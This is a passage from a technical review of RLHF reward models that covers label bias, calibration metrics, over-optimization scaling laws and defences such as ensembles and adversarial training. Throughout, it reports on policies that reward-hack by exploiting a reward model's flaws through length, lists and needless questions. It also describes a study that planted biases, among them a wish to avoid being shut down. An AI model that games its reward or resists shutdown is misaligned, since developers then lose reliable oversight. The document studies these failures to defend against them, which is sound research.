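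Another option is to have two models argue for opposite answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people without specialist knowledge choose between two statements about a scientific or technological development. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%, when people talked with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for one answer. Using debate to collect preference labels would mean having a separate model argue for each response.

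Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, which did not help their raters. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and debate lengths differed. However, 57.6% is still a low accuracy for a training label.

### Correct labels that still teach a bias

Even if experts judge every pair correctly, the responses they compare come from the policy, so any habit that correlates with quality in those responses will also correlate with the experts' preferences. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy to have such a habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the policy wrote either a good response that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, each about half the time.

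GPT-4.1, used in place of human labellers, ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.2% of the resulting preference pairs, only the preferred response mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. When people labelled responses in a survey, the figures were 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two responses had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The reward model trained on its labels gave the higher score to the response with "AI" in 76.9% of such pairs.

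The Bradley–Terry model allows this because it fits only differences in score. Suppose the reward is

$$r = a\,q + b\,w$$

where *q* is quality and *w* is 1 if the response contains the word and 0 otherwise. If the preferred response is always one unit better and is always the one with the word, the difference in score is *a* + *b*. The reward model predicts the same 88% preference with *a* = 2 and *b* = 0 as with *a* = 1 and *b* = 1. Under the second solution, the policy can gain a point by adding the word to any response.

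Training with PPO raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to almost 100%, and response quality also improved. The team then built policies with nine other biases, including sexism, brand promotion and a wish to avoid being shut down. All nine became more common when the team generated several responses and kept the one with the highest reward.

The effect depended on whether biased responses were also better. When they were only slightly better, choosing the best of 16 responses raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When they were no better, their share did not rise. The biased labels also affected ordinary policies, which had no built-in link between bias and quality, but less strongly. PPO raised the share of biased responses from 10.0% to 21.4% in one of these policies and from 11.0% to 15.0% in another. In a dataset made up mostly of ordinary pairs, having the bias only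 in the preferred response in 5% of pairs was enough to produce the effect.

Better labels may not solve the problem on their own. Hahm and colleagues also used four existing reward models that slightly disfavoured the word "AI" when the content was otherwise similar. The bias towards the word still grew, because the policy's best responses contained it. Two reward models designed to resist misleading patterns slowed this growth under PPO but removed much of the improvement in quality.

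Experts could break the link between an unwanted phrase and quality by making edits like those in LAMP. If they delete only the phrase from a good response, the original and edited versions differ only in that phrase. Training the policy to imitate the edited versions would teach it to write good responses without the phrase. The experts would have to notice the phrase first, which is easy if it is a brand name but harder if it has a slight political slant.

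Hahm and colleagues created the link themselves, so they leave open whether the problem arises in ordinary training. Length may be a mild natural example. If the longer responses in NVIDIA's data were usually better, its specialists could have judged every pair purely on quality and still produced a reward model that rewards length.

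## Whether the scores are calibrated

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be wrong about how strongly experts prefer one to the other. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability that experts prefer the first response, and the reward model is calibrated if those probabilities match how often they do. For example, among pairs where it gives the first response an 80% chance of being preferred, experts should prefer that response 80% of the time.

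### Measuring calibration

Suppose two reward models score the same 300 pairs of replies, and model B's scores are exactly twice model A's.

| Pairs | Labellers chose the higher-scoring reply | A's score gap | A's prediction | B's score gap | B's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 0.5 | 62% | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 73% | 1 | 73% | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 88% | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

Both models pick the preferred reply 74% of the time. Model A is perfectly calibrated, while model B is overconfident by 11, 15 and 10 points.

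Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number. It sorts the predictions into bins and averages the gap between prediction and outcome, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert f_m-p_m\rvert$$

Here *n*ₘ is the number of pairs in bin *m*, *p*ₘ is the average prediction and *f*ₘ is the observed frequency. Model A's ECE is 0 and model B's is 0.12.

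The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if labellers preferred the response and 0 if they did not. If the true frequency is *f* and the prediction is *p*, the expected score is

$$f(1-p)^2+(1-f)p^2=f(1-f)+(p-f)^2$$

The first term is smallest when the model can separate clear cases from doubtful ones, and the second term is the calibration error. Lower scores are better, and model A scores 0.179 while model B scores 0.194.

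A third model that gave 50% for every pair would have an ECE of 0 if the pairs were in random order, but its Brier score would be 0.25. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) make the same point about constant guesses, so they do not use ECE to decide between methods.

ECE also depends on the order of the responses in each pair. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) explains that if the preferred response always comes first, the outcome is always 1, so only a model that always gives the first response a 100% chance of being preferred can reach an ECE of 0. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models from ETH Zurich, avoids this problem by counting each pair in both orders.

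### Confidence and noisy labels

Doubling the scores changed model B's calibration but not its accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. Halving them would fix the calibration without retraining, but a developer needs fresh labels to find out that 2 is the right divisor. Ordinary training can produce this overconfidence. Once a model ranks its training pairs correctly, training can still lower the Bradley–Terry loss by widening the gaps between scores, and the wider gaps may be too large for new pairs.

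Noisy labels should have the opposite effect. Suppose 95% of psychologists would choose reply A if they read carefully, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake. The share of labels that favour A is then 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5%, or 86%. A model calibrated to those labels gives A a lead of 1.8 points instead of 2.9. When experts agree only 53% of the time, as they did on AI safety proposals, a calibrated model's probability for the favoured response should average at most about 62%.

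*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports an experiment in which more label noise in the training data lowered a reward model's calibration error on the benchmark RewardBench. Label noise carries no information about quality, so the likely reason is that the model had been overconfident and the noise shrank the gaps between its scores.

If a filter drops dissenting ratings, as NVIDIA's did, a model calibrated to the remaining labels will overestimate how often the next expert agrees. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead describes training LLM judges to predict the full split of opinion among raters. When only one label per pair is available, the judge states a probability, and reinforcement learning rewards it with either the negative Brier score or the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. Both rewards are highest on average when the judge gives the true frequency. The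 logarithm penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Raising the probability of a wrong prediction from 90% to 99% doubles the logarithmic penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, but raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98.

### Tests on fixed data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports an early calibration test at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose the better of two responses at each turn. The team then plotted how often its reward models picked the preferred response against the difference in score. Reward models trained only on helpfulness judgments followed the Bradley–Terry curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments were slightly underconfident.

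The reward models were well calibrated on average but still made confident mistakes on unusual text. In one test pair, the better response to a question about US presidential elections admitted to not knowing the answer, and the worse one gave a polished explanation with subtle errors. The reward models scored the worse one much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written it, whereas all the training responses came from language models, which may explain the mistake.

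*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) was an early paper to measure the expected calibration error (ECE) of reward models, and later work has usually found moderate errors. In *RewardUQ*, models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench. The team had chosen its training settings partly for low calibration error on other data, so reward models in general may have higher errors. The models were trained on labels from AI feedback.

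*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) covers many of the reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses. The more accurate models tended to be better calibrated. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labels to fit a correction to Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model, which brought its ECE to 0.022 on RM-Bench and 0.030 on RewardBench 2. A scalar reward model can therefore give good probabilities for pairs that resemble its training data, with few extra labels.

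The score of a single response is not a probability, because comparisons don't determine its absolute level. Agnihotri and Kapoor applied the logistic function to Skywork's raw scores and treated the results as probabilities that the answers were correct. The average probability was 90%, but only 47% of the answers were correct.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) addresses this by replacing the score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model is a language model, and the probabilities are the ones it gives to the digits as its next word. The chance that response *A* beats response *B* is the chance that its rating is higher:

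$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_A(s)\sum_{t<s}p_B(t)$$

If *A* is equally likely to be rated 6 or 8 and *B* is equally likely to be rated 5 or 7, *A* wins in three of the four combinations, so its predicted chance of winning is 75%. Training raises this probability for the preferred response. The average rating can serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

A second method, region flooding tuning, adds labels that mark each response as bad, normal or good. Training pushes the ratings of bad responses into the range 1 to 3, normal ones into 4 to 6 and good ones into 7 to 9. On RewardBench, an untrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had an expected calibration error of 26.7%. Training on preferences reduced this to 10.6%, and adding the quality labels reduced it to 5.2%.

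This is a large improvement, but the test grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and compared them with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, instead of using preference pairs. Only the last model had trained on labels of that kind, which gave it an advantage. On RewardBench, it picked the preferred response less often than the model trained without quality labels, 88.9% of the time against 91.3%.

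### Score size during reinforcement learning

GRPO without division by the standard deviation keeps score differences at their full size. If two replies differ by 1 point, their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If the reward model exaggerates the difference to 3 points, they are +1.5 and −1.5, and the update is three times as large. The exaggeration also changes the final policy. With a KL coefficient of 1, the better reply's final share should be 73% when the true gap is 1 point, but model B would raise it to 88%.

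Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL coefficient, so a developer who tunes the coefficient may correct a uniform scaling error without noticing it. Errors that vary by topic are harder to correct. If the reward model exaggerates differences between replies about grief but not between replies about insomnia, the prompts about grief will dominate training. Dividing each prompt's scores by their standard deviation removes this imbalance, but it also removes real differences in importance between prompts.

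Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, make a more formal argument for calibration. Let *c* be 1 if an attempt at a task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let *r* be the reward model's estimate of the chance of success. If *r* is calibrated, they argue, the average update is the same whether training uses *r* or *c*:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

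The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes response *y* more likely. The equation holds if the reward is calibrated separately for each kind of response that the policy can learn to write. Overall calibration is not enough. A constant reward equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing. Or suppose long answers succeed 60% of the time and short ones 80%, but all receive a reward of 70%. With equal numbers of each, the reward is calibrated overall but doesn't train the policy to write short answers.

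Shum and colleagues also compared two reward models for software agents. Using either model to choose among an agent's attempts raised the agent's success rate by a similar amount (4.7 and 4.5 points). Training with the first model, which was three times better calibrated, went smoothly, but training with the second collapsed. The second model was also clearly worse at ranking successful attempts above failed ones in general, so the experiment cannot show how much its poorer calibration contributed to the collapse. The labels came from software tests, not experts.

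Calibration can also drift as the policy changes. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training. The reward model's scores predicted a considerably larger improvement than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the difference arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. Score gaps may also fail to add up. If A leads B by 2 points and B leads C by 2, the formula gives A a 98% chance of being preferred to C, though people may be less sure. The team also suspected that the reward model overrated the policy's new replies.

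Agnihotri and Kapoor made the most direct measurement. Their company, FuturixAI, had built a model that reads a problem and an answer and gives a probability that the answer is correct. They asked the question with the options in both orders, averaged the two results, and corrected the average *p* with two fitted numbers:

$$r=\sigma\!\left(a\log\frac{p}{1-p}+b\right)$$

With their values of 1.04 for *a* and −0.56 for *b*, a raw probability of 73% becomes 62%. They fitted both values on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then kept them fixed while training a small policy on mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained another policy with an LLM judge that used the same underlying model, prompt and correction procedure.

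| Measured on 25,600 answers from each policy in training | FuturixAI's model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Policy's accuracy on new problems (72.2% before training) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

Both rewards were underconfident on average, and the gap stayed fairly steady over the 100 training steps. The better-calibrated reward did not produce a clearly better policy, since the 1.3-point difference was within the noise. One reason is that in 57% of the groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so either reward had little to distinguish.

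FuturixAI's model became overconfident on problems that the starting policy mostly failed. It gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but 17% were correct, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.11. The calibration correction was based on problems of mixed difficulty and did not carry over to these problems. A similar failure seems likely when a reward model trained on routine counselling conversations scores responses to someone in crisis.

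The results are encouraging, but the company tested its own model, with one run per reward and one small policy. The test also used mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key. For a counselling reply, the best available check is another set of labels from experts, who also disagree with one another.

### The policy's own confidence

The policy's stated confidence should also be calibrated, so that when it tells a user it is 90% sure, it is right 90% of the time. A reward model can damage this calibration by giving higher scores to replies that sound certain. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence rating to the end of responses from RewardBench. When two copies of the same response differed only in this rating, reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for responses that people had rejected.

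Leng and colleagues then trained policies with PPO and asked them to rate their confidence in their answers. These are the ECEs for Llama3-8B on three sets of questions:

| Training | Common sense | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
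| The same prompts, with a corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| The same prompts, with rewards adjusted for confidence | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but their figures are mixed. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell on three of the datasets. On grade-school mathematics, when Llama wrote out its reasoning, PPO lowered the ECE from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. The ECE and the accuracy add up to about 0.99 both before and after PPO, which suggests that the policy's confidence was near 100% on almost every answer and that the error fell because more answers were correct.

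The third row is better evidence because there the reward model scored the stated confidence directly and could pass on its bias. The error rose on all three sets. The effect was smaller for Mistral-7B, the other model in the study.

The corrected reward model had learned to give higher scores to high confidence on responses that people had chosen and to low confidence on those they had rejected. The last method leaves the reward model unchanged and uses it to score the answer without its confidence rating. It then raises the reward for confidence if the score is above the running average and lowers it if the score is below. An answer 1 point above average with a stated confidence of 90% gains 0.8 points, and one 1 point below average loses 0.8. This works if high-scoring answers tend to be correct. In counselling or research planning, it could teach the policy to express confidence in any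 answer the reward model scores highly.

Calibrating the reward model to its labellers would not necessarily solve this problem. If 70% of psychologists prefer the more assured of two equally good replies, a calibrated reward model should predict a 70% preference for that reply, and reinforcement learning will then make assured replies far more common. To prevent this, the psychologists would have to judge whether the confidence was justified.

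Rewarding a policy for false agreement does not always measurably harm its calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded a policy for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for using confident language. After training, its expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model, a difference that could easily be chance. Sahoo measured the probabilities the policy gave to the answer options, which may change less than the confidence it expresses in words.

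### The missing test on expert preferences

No one appears to have published a measurement of whether a reward model trained on expert preferences for an open-ended task stays calibrated during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers rather than experts, and the tests on software and mathematics used automatic checks. The nine professional writers agreed with WQRM more often when its scores were further apart, but those scores, which run from 1 to 10, do not give an expected rate of agreement.

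Such a test would be practical. A developer could save the policy at four points in training, collect 500 pairs of its replies at each, and sort each set into five bins of 100 by predicted preference. At two minutes per reply, psychologists would need about 130 hours to judge all 2,000 pairs, compared with 3,400 hours to read every reply in the counselling run. With 100 pairs in a bin, a true rate of 80% would usually be measured as between 72% and 88%, and even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of about 0.03. The test would be precise enough to detect an error as large as model B's.

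## Measuring over-optimization with a simulated expert

Human labels are too expensive for comparing over-optimization across many training runs, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They treated its score as the gold reward, so they could check at any point how far the proxy reward had diverged from it.

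### The experiment

The simulated expert, or gold model, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. A policy wrote pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

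They used both PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the policy itself, but the chosen responses differ from its ordinary ones. The standard formula for the KL divergence between the two is

$$\text{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 responses and 10 for the best of 60,000.

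One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the response with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top response out of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Scores on a single prompt vary erratically, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. As the number of responses grows, the average proxy score keeps rising, while the average gold score rises and then falls.

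### The fitted laws

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the average gold score *R*, measured from the starting policy's average:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method of optimization. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline. The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the curve up to *n* = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning (RL) probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

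The gold score peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so

$$d^*=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta},\qquad R^*=\frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For RL, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so

$$d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R^*=\beta d^*$$

Here is an example with invented coefficients:

| | Best-of-*n* (α = 1, β = 0.25) | RL (α = 0.6, β = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | 4 (*n* ≈ 150) | 55 |
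| Gold score at the peak | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| Gold score at twice that KL | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| KL where the whole gain is gone | 16 (*n* ≈ 24 million) | 403 |

At twice the KL where its gain peaks, the policy keeps 83% of its maximum gain under the best-of-*n* formula and 92% under the RL formula, whatever the coefficients. Stopping somewhat late therefore reduces the average gain only a little, though a few responses could be very bad even when the average is good.

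Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the decline on their own. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, and the expected gold gain is

$$\text{gold gain}=\text{proxy gain}\times\frac{\text{Var(gold)}}{\text{Var(gold)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance, half of the proxy gain is real. Such noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it never makes the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall they observed mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

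### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed in the RL runs. Small changes in β have a large effect because β appears in the exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 106 and raises the best gold score from 1.48 to 1.86.

More labels also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. The threshold may be lower for today's language models, which contain much more knowledge before preference training.

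Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which gold rewards are normally distributed. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows. If log *M* is the smaller of the two, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the gain by only 15%. It also raises the amount of KL worth spending by about 2.3.

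To test the formula, the team had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and recorded the peak gold score. For the smallest proxies, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log *M* explained 99.0%, and a straight line in *M* explained 57.1%. This is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-*n* and an idealized version of RL, but did not train any policies.

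The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both scores peaked at almost the same KL. The optimization method mattered more, since RL needed far more KL than best-of-*n* to produce the same gain. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe or useful for the other.

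Adding a KL penalty during RL raised the proxy score at any given KL but did not raise the gold score. Runs with different penalties followed the same gold curve and stopped at different points along it, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

Direct preference optimization and related methods, which skip the reward model, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula fits these methods' results too, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward. Correcting for length changed the curves but did not stop the over-optimization.

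### What a simulated expert leaves out

The gold model is also flawed. For the riddle about water, the best of 30,000 responses described a pothole, and the gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge". A person would call this over-optimization, but in the experiment it counts as a small improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. The wrong programs that fooled reviewers in the code experiments are an example of that gap.

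The gold model and the proxies all came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. If they share mistakes, the policy can exploit those mistakes without lowering the gold score, and the measured curves will show less over-optimization than there is.

A simulated expert also never disagrees with itself. Later experiments added disagreement by flipping some labels at random. In the noisy version of Aouad and colleagues' test, 33.6% of labels differed from the noiseless ones, and the formula still fit well. But human experts can disagree for consistent reasons, as the psychiatrists did about how clearly a chatbot should state its limits, and a single gold score can't represent them all.

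Gao and colleagues expected their laws to fail for policies that could deliberately manipulate a reward model. They thought their own policies were too weak to do this.

### Ensembles of reward models

One defence is to train several reward models on the same labels and distrust a response when their scores disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose the five models score two replies as follows.

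| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.8 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Reply A wins on the mean because one reward model gave it an extreme score. Reply B wins under the other two rules.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Best-of-*n* showed no over-optimization with the two cautious rules, even at *n* = 12,500, but it still over-optimized with the mean when the labels were noisy. RL against an ensemble also needed a KL penalty, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality. RL against a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which considerably limited the improvement.

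Results on real human preferences were less encouraging. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. The reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, but two built from different language models disagreed more than half the time on which of 16 responses was best.

This variety improved the ensembles. When the team used best-of-*n* with a single reward model to choose summaries of Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built from one language model and 90% for an ensemble built from five. Few developers can afford to train five language models from scratch.

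Even the most varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. After RL, about half of the assistant's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the responses in the preference data. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. Summaries doubled in length in one task, while in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

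The ensembles failed to detect these hacks because all their members gave high scores to the same features. Reward models' scores tend to differ on borderline responses that resemble their training data, but the models can all be wrong in the same way about responses far from it. Training more reward models on the same expert labels would not help if the labels contain the bias, and NVIDIA's labels may contain a length bias.

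### Adversarial training and a defence from 2026

Instead of waiting for the policy to find a reward model's mistakes, a developer can search for them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. Its reward was

$$r_1(x,y)-\lambda\,r_2(x,y)$$

as long as *r*₁, the score from the model under attack, stayed above the average for ordinary responses. The constant λ was usually greater than 1, which pushed the attacker toward responses that the second model considered bad.

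Attacks on three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters, succeeded more than 80% of the time. The models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle.

The team then paired about 1,000 of the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, labelled the ordinary ones as preferred, and retrained the reward model from scratch on the enlarged dataset. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. RL against the new reward model could run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

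This procedure needs no new human labels, but it assumes that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree sharply about it. The assumption held for the attacker's responses, where the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70. For ordinary responses the correlation was −0.05, so penalizing disagreement throughout training, as some ensembles do, may mostly add noise. The reward models might also disagree sharply about an unusual but excellent story, and the procedure would then label it as worse than an ordinary one. The procedure also can't find mistakes that both reward models make.

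Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the reward model as it is and change how much the policy learns from each response. Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how little the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of a response's advantage, and with it the direction of the update:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

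Here *A*ⱼ is the advantage of response *j*, *h*ⱼ is the list of numbers that represents the response in the reward model just before the last layer, and *h̄* is the group's average of these lists. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at distance 1 from the group's average and the second at distance 5, so Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second. With ε at 0.2, the weights are 0.6 and −1, so the update reinforces the first response less strongly than it otherwise would and makes the second less likely.

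The team compared several defences using simulated experts. The table shows how often the gold model scored the policy's response above a reference response.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
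| BSPO, which changes how the reward model is trained | 40.4% | 78.3% | 31.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

SignCert-PO helped most where ordinary training did badly, and made little or no difference to the Qwen summaries. It also helped more when the reward model had less preference data, although even the smallest dataset had 116,000 pairs, far more than most expert datasets. The team chose each method's settings using the gold scores, which would be more expensive for a developer working with human experts.

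The gold score collapsed with SignCert-PO too when the KL coefficient was very small. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes more generally that developers need to both improve the reward and limit how far the policy moves. Coste and colleagues' results with ensembles also suggest this.

### Over-optimization in current training runs

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes over-optimization in the training of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. To improve Beam's conversation, Reflection trained a policy against a generative reward model that compared each answer with a fixed reference answer. In the first version of the training, the policy's performance on the company's automated comparisons peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model. Performance levelled off early in the second version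 and kept improving to the end in the third.

Between versions, Reflection switched to stronger reward models and better reference answers, because the policy had soon learned to beat the easy reference answers almost every time. It also subtracted a penalty for length and added two graders that reduced the reward for known tricks, such as asking needless follow-up questions or asking for clarification instead of answering. The company set the strength of each grader's penalty by how often that grader's warnings matched human labels.

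Every two weeks, people also rated responses from the latest versions of the model on 200 to 300 prompts. Reflection calls human judgments its main defence against over-optimization. The ratings showed that people cared most about covering every part of a request when early versions were weak, and more about staying focused as the model improved. A reward model fitted only to the early labels would have kept rewarding coverage.

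Reflection also tried to predict which habits training would strengthen. If a share *p* of responses shows a habit, and those responses score *g* standard deviations above the others for the same prompt, the log-odds *L* of the habit change at about

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p)$$

where *c* is a constant fitted on one earlier run. With the same *g*, a habit present in half of the responses spreads about five times as fast as one present in 5%, so a rare habit can go unnoticed for some time before it takes off. The company measured *p* and *g* before training began and used the predictions to design penalties, for example against unnecessary formatting.

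In the final check, Reflection's automated judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time. Human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the third version's gains were real, though the overall rates can match even when the judge and the raters disagree about many individual answers.

Amazon limited the risk of over-optimization by keeping RL against a learned reward model short and running it last, which gave the policy less time to exploit the reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes eight stages of training for a model with 106 billion parameters, starting with stages whose rewards are hard to exploit, such as mathematics and programming. The order does not protect what the model learned earlier, because every stage changes the same parameters.

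The team collected no new human labels and used one of Skywork's open 8-billion-parameter reward models, with a penalty for length. With prompts from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to these complex requests, and used simpler conversational prompts instead.

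The released model comes from step 29 of this stage. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, which a language model judges, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following tests that the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. During training, the team also tracked the reward on a separate set of prompts, but those scores came from the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward, so they could not have revealed over-optimization.

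## A reward model of psychologists' preferences and how it was exploited

Sword Health, a digital health company that offers mental health support, trained a reward model on the judgments of real clinical psychologists instead of a simulated expert, and ran into over-optimization. Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, describe how a policy exploited the reward model and how they tried to fix the problem.

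### 30,000 samples and 102,400 replies

The company trained a Bradley–Terry model on about 30,000 samples derived from clinical psychologists' annotations. On its test set, the model picked the preferred reply 78.5% of the time, compared with 72% for the reward models behind InstructGPT. Baldo and colleagues do not report how many psychologists took part or how often they agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how close 78.5% is to the best possible result. Jafari and colleagues cite a review that found that most major RLHF papers also omit agreement figures from their methods sections.

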